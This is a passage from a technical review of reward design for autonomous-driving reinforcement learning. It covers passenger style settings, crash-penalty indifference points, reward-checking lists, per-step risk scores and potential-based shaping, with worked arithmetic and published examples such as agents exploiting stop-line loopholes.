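Wang and colleagues argue that the gain in style is real and the loss in Driving Score is small. Changing the instruction from conservative to aggressive raised their model's efficiency by 18.77% and lowered its Driving Score by 3.89%. SimLingo, the model they started from, gained only 3.70% in efficiency from the same change, and its Driving Score under aggressive instructions was lower than their model's, at 78.56. With fixed weights, the aggressive and conservative drives differed by less than 3% in efficiency, so a passenger who asked for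 a faster drive would hardly have noticed a difference.

The style gain is real, but the loss looks larger when one counts failures. The share of routes that failed was 28.44% under the conservative instruction and 32.64% under the aggressive one, an increase of about one seventh. We can't tell from the Driving Score how many of the extra failures were collisions.

The fixed-weight version still let the threshold β vary with the instruction, and it scored no worse under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones. Loosening the threshold alone therefore did no visible harm in these tests. The other version changed both the weights and the preferred speed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

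Results for individual drivers are more uneven. Wang and colleagues recorded thirty people in a driving simulator and gave the model a profile of each driver to imitate. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction cut the Driving Score for one fast driver's profile from 95.10 to 84.02, while the average speed rose from 8.06 to 9.58 m/s. Three other profiles, including one almost as fast, lost between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Each figure comes from only three routes, so a loss of 33 points on a single route could account for the whole drop. The result is reason enough to test aggressive settings in emergency braking, but three routes are too few to estimate the risk. Conservative instructions raised the score in seven of eight comparisons.

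Wang and colleagues also compared *Drive My Way* with an adaptation of Surmann's method that had sliders for speed and comfort. Human evaluators rated how closely each model's driving resembled that of a given person. The slider method got 3.5 to 6.2 out of 10, and *Drive My Way* got 7.8 to 8.7. These ratings support using a richer description of the driver than two sliders, but they don't show that the safety threshold has to change. How much it has to change depends on what passengers mean by style. Acceleration and cornering can vary a good deal at the same following distance, but a passenger who wants to follow other cars closely is asking for a smaller safety margin.

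### A style reward with no safety term

*Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) leaves safety out of the style reward, so a passenger has no safety weight to turn down. Its M-Diffusion Planner first learns from recorded human driving. It then gets a separate output layer for each style, and reinforcement learning adjusts only that layer, using a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance as the reward. For safety, the planner relies on the driving it learned earlier and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

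Fan and colleagues checked each style's planned paths for collisions in 2,000 recorded eight-second scenes. The collision rate was 0.85% for the base planner, 0.90% for the conservative style, 1.10% for the comfortable style and 1.20% for the aggressive style. They call these rates low and the increases small. The aggressive style had 24 collisions and the base planner had 17. Chance could explain that difference, which is about one standard error if the counts are treated as independent. The recorded traffic couldn't react to the planner.

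In interactive simulation, every driving style did worse than the base planner on most tests. Even the conservative style fell from 87.21 to 76.02 on one set of routes. A further experiment suggests why. When Fan and colleagues rewarded only slower driving and gentler acceleration, average speed fell from 5.02 to 4.06 over twenty rounds of training, and the planning score fell from 93.31 to 62.13. Slowness itself explains part of that drop, because the score includes progress. A broader reward that also covered safety and smoothness left the score at 78.61, but speed hardly changed. A request for caution can therefore make a planner worse if the reward covers only the outward signs of caution.

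### One policy trained under many weights

Reward conditioning means training one policy under many reward weights and giving it the current weights as input. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it in GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which copies of one policy drove 1.6 billion km alongside one another. In later simulated tests, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes the result as a policy that can drive cautiously or assertively on demand. It repairs failures by going back to a moment before the failure and trying other driving styles from there.

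The collision weight usually varies in these systems. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* and *Pictura* (2026) both draw it at random between 0 and 3 for each agent, so a few agents receive almost no penalty for crashing. The designers fix the weights for actual use. *Scaling Self-Play* has one "careful-driver" setting, with the collision and red-light weights at their maximums of 3.0 and 1.0. It sets the speeding weight to zero, although the simulator caps the vehicles' speed anyway.

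A passenger therefore has no influence on safety in these systems as published. But the trained network can still drive recklessly, and a style button connected to its inputs would let the passenger change every weight, including those for safety. The training scheme in *Argus* (2026) would suit such a button better. In its later phase, the penalties for events that end a drive stay at their final values while the other weights still vary from agent to agent, so the policy learns many driving styles under the same crash penalties.

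Conditioning can also reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), an ordinary self-play policy scored 99.29% on reaching its goals, while a version conditioned on the reward weights for goals, collisions and leaving the road scored 94.70%. GIGAFLOW's results suggest that this loss is avoidable, at least at a much larger scale.

### How the Tartu agents responded to their weights

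Sisask and colleagues measured how the random weights affected the Tartu agents. The collision weight C, drawn between 0 and 1, also determined whether a crash ended the drive. The drive ended only if C was at least 0.5, so an agent with a lower weight could hit a car and keep collecting rewards.

In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with C below 0.1. Such vehicles should appear in about 19% of pairs, so a pair that included one was about four times as likely to collide as a pair without one. How heavily the other vehicle weighted collisions made little difference. If a passenger could choose such a low C, people in other cars would bear much of the risk, and driving carefully would do little to protect them.

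Agents left the road more often when the weight on the penalty for doing so was below 0.25, but above that level the weight made no difference. A slider connected to this weight would have no effect over three quarters of its range and would make the driving dangerous near the low end.

For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the six penalty and lane-keeping weights to their maximum. Agents rarely trained with such a combination, because the weights were drawn independently for each drive. Only about 3 drives in 10 million have all six within 10% of the maximum, or around 20 drives in the entire training of one of their two networks. The policy therefore has to generalise from lower weights, though the off-road result suggests that behaviour changes little near the top of the range.

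### What the most careful setting left out

Even at these weights, the agents had a Driving Score of about 30 on CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the agents had never seen CARLA's maps. The better of the two networks hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, so collisions were not the main difference.

Red lights were a bigger problem. The researchers inspected 110 violations by that network. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward did not. In the other 16%, the agent pulled into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the stop line and went through on red. It avoided a penalty because the reward only penalised touching a red stop line, and each line covered only the lane entering the junction.

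This is a specification failure, and raising the red-light weight would make it worse, because the detour would then avoid a larger penalty. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. As far as they could tell, GIGAFLOW used a very similar reward but ran very few red lights, so an agent won't necessarily find a loophole in its reward.

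Other gaps came from rules that the reward didn't mention:

- **Stop signs:** the reward had no term for stopping. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to. In 14% the agent failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
- **Priority:** in 63 staged meetings between a main road and a side road, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome once.
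- **Pedestrians:** at 64 crossings, the agent stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove past in front of them in 15% of cases.

Changing the weights would not have fixed these problems, because the reward had no relevant term to increase. The agents had learned to share the road in a way that suited copies of themselves. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* and add a small amount of human driving data to training. Sisask and colleagues suggest this for yielding at stop lines, because they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has given way.

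### Preferences learned from people

A designer may not know how to write "sporty" as a formula and may prefer to learn it from people's judgements. The usual method shows a rater two drives, A and B, and fits a score V such that

P(the rater picks A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Suppose raters compare clips of close following with clips of a safe gap, and pick close following 90% of the time because it looks brisk and nothing bad happens. The fitted difference in V is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 in favour of close following. If 1 in 1,000 of the close-following clips instead ends in a crash, and every rater then picks the safe gap, the share choosing close following falls to 89.9% and the difference to 2.19. When the score depends only on speed and distance, the crashes barely change it, because each counts as one lost comparison however many people it hurts. Collecting more ratings would make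 the estimate of 2.19 more precise but would not give the crashes more weight.

Raters would need to judge the danger rather than the outcome, for instance by seeing what would have happened if the car in front had braked hard. The designer can also use the score learned from ratings only for driving style and write the safety term separately.

A single overall rating mixes the user's preference with safety. In a study of instructed driving styles, Wang and colleagues had five evaluators give each drive a single mark covering how well it followed the instruction, its comfort and efficiency, and how safe it felt. For overtaking, two evaluators gave their highest marks to the conservative drives, two to the aggressive ones and one to the neutral ones. The marks seem to reflect the evaluators' tastes as well as the quality of the driving, and one can't recover the safety judgement from them.

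Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, learn a style value by comparing only which of two actions is more aggressive. They label the comparisons with a written rule instead of human raters. The rule counts more speed and throttle as more aggressive, as well as closeness to another vehicle within 20 metres. The passenger then moves a slider from −1 to 1, and the model imitates recorded driving of that style. The comparisons don't treat aggression as good, so they don't reward risk by themselves. But the rule puts speed and closeness on the same scale, so a passenger who wants to go faster also asks for smaller gaps.

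STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance in twenty random simulated scenarios, compared with 78.6% for a similar model with three fixed styles. Liu and colleagues don't report these results by slider position. They note that a single slider value can produce both full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at a junction, so drivers may have to keep adjusting it.

Learning from recorded driving has a related weakness. To match a driver's long-term habits, *Drive My Way* rewards the model for acting as that driver did, with no safety term in that part of the training. If the driver usually follows closely and has never crashed, the reward favours following closely. The recordings for both systems also come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Liu and colleagues asked their drivers to show varied styles, which could include turning left across oncoming traffic without slowing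 down.

### Selectable profiles on the road

Regulators have already dealt with driving profiles that affect safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 Tesla cars with a "rolling stop" function, which let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled it in the profile settings. According to The Drive, the function came with the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles. CarExpert reported that "Assertive" also kept a closer gap to the car ahead and changed lanes more often.

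The function also required that the car detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, that visibility be good enough, and that every road into the junction have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise the car stopped completely. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, the company decided on a recall and disabled the function through a software update.

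The recall report describes a designed function with explicit conditions and mentions no learned reward, so the case isn't evidence about credit assignment, but it is relevant to which choices a maker can offer. Tesla had limited the preference to situations it considered low-risk, yet the report still lists the failure to stop as a defect that may increase the risk of collision. To avoid the same result, a reward designer should keep legal duties such as stopping out of the part of the reward that users can adjust.

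The regulator was already investigating 2.9 million vehicles with Tesla's driving software when it asked Tesla about the later "Mad Max" profile. The investigation was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Those figures cover the software as a whole, so they don't show how much any one profile contributed.

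## Checking the trade-off on paper before training

A reward function scores any drive someone can describe, so a designer can work out much of how a "hurry" setting affects safety before training anything. Knox and colleagues set out eight checks for this purpose and applied them to published driving rewards. In the 2023 journal version of their article, failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

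| | Check | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe shaping | Separates the terms that measure outcomes from those that only hint at how to behave, and justifies each hint |
| 2 | Ordering | Takes two drives where people agree which is better, and scores both |
| 3 | Risk tolerance | Computes the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same, and compares it with the risk people accept |
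| 4 | Loopholes | Scores a trained agent's bad habit against the same drive without the habit |
| 5 | Missing outcomes | Lists what matters in a drive and looks for anything that has no term |
| 6 | Redundant terms | Looks for outcomes that two terms both count |
| 7 | Trial and error | Asks whether anyone tuned the reward until the agent behaved well |
| 8 | Incomplete description | Writes down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive |

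A hurry setting can fail several of these checks at once. Adding a bonus for speed to a reward for progress counts the same saved minutes twice (check 6). A bonus for overtaking is a hint about how to arrive sooner, but the agent receives it even when overtaking saves no time (check 1). Hints that sound cautious can also go wrong, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

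### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so they had to write to the other nine research teams. Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds hints to the reward to guide learning, and two more arguably did. Eight of the thirteen were among the ten studied closely, and none of those eight explicitly separated the hints from the outcomes the designers wanted.

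The ordering check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The reward published with the CARLA simulator gave 1 point per metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' account, subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway scored 501 and staying parked scored 0. Their calculations assume that everything before the crash goes as well as possible, which raises the crash's score, but a less favourable assumption would hardly close a gap of 500 points.

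### The indifference point

Two rewards passed the ordering check, and a harder question shows how little that means. Suppose a policy completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. At the indifference point, driving this way scores the same on average as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One of the two rewards, for crossing a junction, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful left turn takes about four seconds and scores 0.8. A crash halfway through scores −10.1, and a car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a successful turn, p, is 0.835, so driving scores higher on average as long as fewer than about one turn in six ends in a crash.

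To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into distance. There are p/(1 − p) completed trips for each crashed one, and the crashed trip adds another half, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The turn is about 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 km per crash. The other reward that passed gave 1.02 km. (The article prints a score of −515.71 for that reward's crash, which leaves out a term for speed. The correct score is about −2,342, and the published 1.02 km agrees with it.)

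None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16-to-17-year-old in the United States. Knox and colleagues estimated that such a driver crashes roughly once every 2,000 km, and a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under the strictest reward. The estimate for the teenager is rough because it counts only crashes reported to the police and multiplies a sober teenager's rate by 37. Measuring crashes per kilometre is also harsh on a reward that covers only junctions, because human drivers' kilometres include long easy stretches. But even measured per turn, crashing on one turn in six is unacceptable.

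The score for staying put matters as much as the collision penalty. The junction reward penalizes declining the left turn, which lowers the distance per crash at which driving outscores staying put from 0.26 km to 0.11 km. A small bonus for every time step without a collision has the opposite effect, because a parked car collects it too and driving has to be safer to score higher. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this bonus among published reward terms.

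### What a hurry bonus does to the distance

The formula becomes much simpler when a parked car scores 0 and the reward for a trip builds up evenly along the way. Call the trip length L, the reward for a full trip R and the crash penalty C. A crash halfway scores R/2 − C, so at the indifference point

0 = pR + (1 − p)(R/2 − C), which gives p/(1 − p) = C/R − 1/2

Adding back the half trip cancels the 1/2:

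kilometres per crash = L × C/R

The same cancellation happens wherever on the route the crash occurs. The formula requires C to be larger than R/2, because otherwise a drive that crashes halfway scores at least as well as staying parked. Discounting doesn't change the result if the risk is spread evenly along the drive, because it shrinks each kilometre's reward and expected penalty by the same factor. It does change the result when a risky action earns reward now and the crash comes later.

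Take a 10 km trip worth 100 points, with a crash penalty of 1,000. The indifference point is 10 × 1,000/100, or one crash every 100 km. Now add a hurry bonus of 20 points per trip and leave the safety term alone:

| Reward for a full trip | Crash penalty | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 120 (hurry bonus of 20) | 1,000 | 83 |
| 200 (hurry bonus of 100) | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
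| 120 (hurry bonus of 20) | 10,000,000 | 833,000 |

A designer who wants a million kilometres per crash therefore needs a penalty of ten million points, or twelve million with the hurry bonus. Few designers arrive at these numbers by intuition, perhaps because they seem far too large next to a trip worth 100 points.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which makes the choice of weights less arbitrary. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth 10 dollars to the passenger, the formula gives one death every 11.6 million km. The public, and not only the passenger, should have a say in whether that rate is acceptable, and stating it as a number lets people debate it.

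Staying parked is also a weak baseline, because a passenger in a hurry is choosing between two ways of driving. The same method works with a calm drive as the safe option. Suppose the calm drive never crashes and scores 100, while the hurried one scores 120 if it succeeds and 60 − 1,000 = −940 if it crashes halfway. The two have the same expected score at one crash in 53 hurried trips, or one every 525 km. With this reward, a perfect learner would accept almost a 2% risk of a crash on each trip to earn the bonus.

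### Every setting at its extremes

Designers should repeat the calculation for every combination of settings that a passenger can choose. If the settings are weights on separate terms, and the score stays positive for a completed trip, the worst case for a given trip occurs with each weight at its minimum or maximum. Three independent weights therefore need eight calculations. A setting that moves a threshold, such as the time-to-collision below which a gap counts as dangerous, also needs checking at intermediate values.

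The Tartu simulator's random weights show why the corners matter. Sisask and colleagues multiply the whole collision penalty by its weight, so a crash at any speed carries no penalty when the weight is zero. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a weight from 0 to 3 but does not apply it to the part of the penalty that grows with speed, so a crash at 15 m/s still carries a penalty of 1.5 when the weight is zero. That is more than the 1.0 reward for reaching a goal. A passenger's slider should keep a minimum collision penalty of this kind, but a much larger one.

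Even the top of the Tartu range penalises crashes lightly. At that setting, a crash at 15 m/s cancels the reward from ten waypoints. Waypoints are five seconds apart at that speed, so the indifference point is one crash every 750 metres. Yet at the maximum weights, the better Tartu network had about as few collisions as GIGAFLOW's policy.

The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which the reward still favours driving. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because an agent has no reason to crash that often if careful driving earns just as much. But a hurry setting adds a bonus for driving faster, so careful driving earns less by comparison. A lenient reward that did no harm in ordinary traffic can then start to produce crashes.

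### The blocked road

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the penalty for waiting causes a crash. A stationary obstacle blocks the only way to the destination. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but an agent that loses points for every moment without progress may score higher by driving into the obstacle, because the crash ends the drive and the waiting penalties would otherwise add up to more than the collision penalty.

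One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so ten seconds of waiting loses as many points as a crash. Waiting out the 50-second time limit loses 50 points, or about 29 with the discounting used in training. A hurry setting that doubled the time penalty would make five seconds of waiting as bad as a crash.

*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) has the same problem. Its reward subtracts 500 points for a collision and about 5 for each step spent standing still, so a hundred steps of waiting lose about as many points as one crash. The paper limits the total waiting penalty by ending the drive after ten seconds at very low speed.

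Abouelazm and colleagues argue that changing the weights may reduce the problem but can't fully resolve it, because the reward penalises only the collision, not the risky approach to it, so they add a term for that risk. Their argument about weights is right if the car can wait forever and the designer doesn't discount. With a time limit or discounting, the waiting cost has a maximum, and any collision penalty above that maximum makes colliding score worse than waiting. If each step of waiting costs w, the maximum is w times the number of steps allowed, or w/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ and no time limit.

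Their own reward also needs this check. It doesn't penalise running out of time, but its desired-speed term subtracts 0.125 points for each step the car is stationary. A collision at almost zero speed subtracts 25 points. If we ignore the risk term, 200 steps of waiting without discounting lose as many points as that collision. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting can't exceed 12.5 points, so the car should wait.

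### Penalties that keep the car parked

The usual objection to a penalty in the millions is that the agent will learn not to drive. Early in training, the agent crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty its best option is to stay still, and then it never learns to drive better.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports something like this in its comparison methods. Two agents that received −1 for a collision and nothing else ended up hardly moving. Their reward gave them no reason to move, so a parked car would get the best possible score whatever the size of the penalty. A third agent is better evidence, because its reward also rewarded driving forward, with the heaviest penalty on collisions. It drove comfortably but often too cautiously, which the paper attributes to the large safety penalties.

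Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The low early penalties are a temporary form of reward shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the true reward favours.

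The distance formula shows how fast the penalty can rise. In the worked example, driving earns 10 points per kilometre, so it beats staying parked only while the penalty is less than 10 times the average number of kilometres the agent currently drives per crash. The penalty must be under 20 for an agent that crashes every 2 km, but it can rise to nearly 10,000 once the agent crashes every 1,000 km. If the agent stops improving before the penalty reaches ten million, it will end up parked, which is correct by the designer's own standard, just as people decline to drive in bad enough weather.

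This schedule is a proposal. In the journal article, Knox and colleagues still leave learning from a reward that passes their first three checks to others. The schedule also doesn't remove the noise that very large penalties bring, and its last stages need an enormous amount of driving. At one crash per million kilometres, the 1.6 billion km driven in GIGAFLOW would include about 1,600 crashes, but a small project might have none.

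### Tuning until the driving looks right

Most designers don't do this arithmetic. Eight of the research teams in the survey told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Tuning the reward by watching test drives can leave a bad trade-off in place because crashes are rare. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test drives without a crash. The designer sees fast, competent driving and stops tuning. If the designer does notice tailgating, raising the comfort penalty may stop it in the test traffic, but the crash penalty is still too small, and the agent may take some other risk on a different road.

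The result also depends on the learner. An agent that hasn't trained for long may drive safely under a reward that favours risk because it hasn't yet found the risky behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent time to find that behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They found similar overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards.

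The experts in that study also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole drive. On the blocked road, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 50 over 500 steps, which outweighs a collision penalty of 10, but someone judging each step separately could dismiss the 0.1 as trivial.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. A designer may adjust hints that are separate from the true reward, and may correct the true reward if the agent's behavior reveals an outcome the designer overlooked. In both cases, the designer sets the crash penalty by deciding how much risk is acceptable, not by reacting to how the latest agent drove.

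Language models now automate the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write reward code for simulated robots, train a policy, and revise the code using the results. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. On one task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers rated videos of the policies, and their success ratings on the assistive tasks agreed only weakly with the benchmark, partly because force is hard to see on video. A small chance of a crash is just as hard to see in a video of fast driving.

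### Whether practice has improved

Abouelazm and colleagues' 2024 review notes that designers who tune weights by hand still have no clear guidelines for balancing the objectives. The only method it found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list, which it describes as hard to apply. Searching by hand for every behaviour that a reward might accidentally encourage is indeed impractical in traffic, but the ordering and risk checks need only a few sums.

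Li and colleagues still describe a weighted sum as the typical driving reward and call effective reward design an open problem. They are more accepting of shaping, which they consider useful until someone finds a better way to learn, provided that designers examine its side effects. They also doubt that better weights alone would help much, since agents may keep favouring whichever term has the largest values. Neither review reports new indifference points, so there is no later figure to compare with the seven failures out of nine.

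Individual rewards from the past two years suggest that many would still fail:

- In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1.0, a collision costs 0.75, and the drive continues afterwards. An agent that hits one car and still arrives scores 0.25, which is more than a parked car gets.
- *CaRL* (2025) pays for the share of the route completed and subtracts 1.0 for a collision. If a full route adds up to 1 point, the indifference point is one crash per trip length. If it adds up to 100, a crash costs only as much as 1% of the route.
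- *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores any 3.2-second stretch with a collision at −5 in total, so progress just before the crash no longer offsets it. Progress in earlier stretches still counts, though, and a clean stretch could earn about 27 if each step's progress score is close to its maximum of 1.

These calculations show only what the rewards permit, and the trained agents may drive much better. All three are research rewards with no passenger setting. Anyone who adds a passenger setting should redo the calculation before training.

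Some of this checking can be automated. CARD, one of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps drives from earlier rounds and, before any training, tests whether a new reward ranks the successful drives above the failed ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. The metric compares distributions of outcomes, so a person can rank a fast drive with a small chance of a crash against a slower drive with no such chance. The metric is only as reliable as the person's answers, and people may find it hard to say whether they would accept one crash in 100,000 trips or one in a million.

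## Expressing safety as a rare penalty, a frequent hint or an ended episode

After deciding how much a crash should count, a designer still has to decide when the agent loses those points. A penalty at impact is the simplest choice, but it comes rarely and late, after the action that caused the crash. A hint, such as a small deduction for every step spent too close to another car, comes often and soon after the action that caused the danger. Ending the drive at a collision deducts nothing by itself, but the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. Many published rewards combine these methods.

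In the tailgating example, following closely averaged −3 points per trip (2 for preference, minus an average of 5 for rare crashes), and the learner needed about 11,100 trips to rank it below keeping a safe gap. Suppose the designer replaces the crash penalty with a hint that deducts 5 points on every trip with a short gap. The average is still −3, but every such trip now scores −3, so one trip of each kind is enough to rank the two actions.

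But the designer has to supply the number 5, which the learner would otherwise have estimated from crashes. If the designer guesses 1, following closely scores +1 and the agent learns to tailgate. A hint can therefore fix an attribution failure while causing a specification failure. Keeping the crash penalty alongside the hint protects against a low guess, though the penalty is still as noisy as before.

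### A risk score at every step

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues score risk at every step. They adapt Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the minimum safe distance between vehicles. When the agent follows another car, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as possible while the agent accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. The clearance needed is

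r = distance while accelerating + agent's braking distance − leader's braking distance

With their parameters and both cars at 6 m/s, r is 2.1 + 7.6 − 2.3, or about 7.4 metres. For a car straight ahead at a gap of g metres, the penalty is

[(g/r)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

The penalty is 0.06 at the full clearance, 0.78 at half of it and 1 at contact. A second penalty has the same shape but a fixed clearance of 2 metres, and each has a weight of one half. Closing from 7.4 to 3.7 metres therefore lowers the agent's reward by about 0.36 points per step, starting immediately. When paths cross, a penalty based on time-to-collision replaces the one based on worst-case distance. When several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest counts.

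The weights come from a hierarchy. Abouelazm and colleagues scale each objective to the same range and multiply it by 0.25 for each level below the top:

| Objective | Weight per step |
|---|---|
| Progress | 1 |
| Risk | 1 |
| Desired speed and lane position | 0.25 |
| Comfort | 0.0625 |

Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point per step. Arrival adds up to 50 points, leaving the road subtracts 50, and a collision subtracts between 25 and 50 depending on speed.

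These weights don't guarantee that safety outranks the other objectives, because the reward still adds them all up. A step at full speed earns as much as the greatest possible risk takes away. A passenger's preference placed at the comfort level would earn at most 0.0625 points per step, but 800 steps at that rate would offset a collision at top speed. Abouelazm and colleagues chose not to rank progress last because the agent might then learn to stand still.

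Three agents were trained in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested at three junctions not used in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Density | How the drive ended | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | Off the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
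| 0.5 | At the goal | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 | Off the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | At the goal | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The paper's headline 21% average reduction in collisions matches the difference in percentage points between the last two agents, averaged over all the densities tested. In relative terms, the risk score cut collisions by 38% to 45%. Slower driving doesn't explain the reduction at the lowest density, where average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s.

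However, the agent with the risk score left the road more often. At the highest density, episodes ending off the road rose by 12.8 points while collisions fell by 23.9. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. It probably happens because the risk score covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so swerving away from a car lowers the penalty even when it takes the agent towards that edge.

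The experiment shows that the risk score helps, but it doesn't show why. The score changed both which drives earn the most reward and how soon the agent loses points for danger, so the improvement could come from better specification, better credit assignment or both.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Knox and colleagues point out that researchers use "safe" in a special sense for reward shaping: a safe hint is one that won't harm learning, whatever it does for people on the road. The usual guarantee is that the best policies are the same with and without the hint. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a hint of this form has that property:

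F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is a number the designer assigns to each state to show how promising it is, and s′ is the next state. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

Suppose Φ is −10 when the gap is short and 0 when it is safe, with γ = 0.99. The car loses 9.9 points when it shortens the gap, earns 0.1 for each further step at the short gap, and earns 10 when it returns to a safe gap. These amounts add up to zero when discounted to the moment the gap became short, however long the car stayed close.

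The same cancellation happens over a whole drive, because the agent gains each state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for a drive of N steps as

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, and the middle term is zero if the potential is zero where the drive ends. Every action's Q-value in a state then shifts by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

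Hints without this balance can teach an agent to collect points instead of completing its task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A driving agent that earned points for widening the gap to the car ahead, but lost none for closing it, could likewise speed up and brake repeatedly.

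Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, so it can't repair a specification failure. If the crash penalty is only 1,000, following closely still has the higher return. Shaping also doesn't reduce the 11,100 trips if the learner compares totals for whole drives, since every total from the same start shifts equally. It does help learners that rely on value estimates. Early in training, those estimates contain nothing about short gaps, and the immediate loss of 9.9 points makes up for that until the estimates improve. Klassen notes that the optimal value function would be an ideal potential, because it would leave no later reward to predict.

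Shaping can change which ending the agent prefers if the potential is not zero where a drive ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, worth 0 and 100 points, whose potentials are 1,000 and 10. Shaping changes their scores to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a drive stops, including at a time limit, prevents this.

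Suppose the potential is the percentage of the route completed. Without the correction, an agent that crashes at 90% keeps most of the hints it has collected, but the correction takes them away at impact. With the short-gap potential, the correction instead gives the agent 10 points back when it crashes. These points only cancel the earlier deduction, so the crash penalty has to come from the original reward.

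*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. A designer can therefore start with a crude estimate of danger and improve it later.

### Common safety hints under this test

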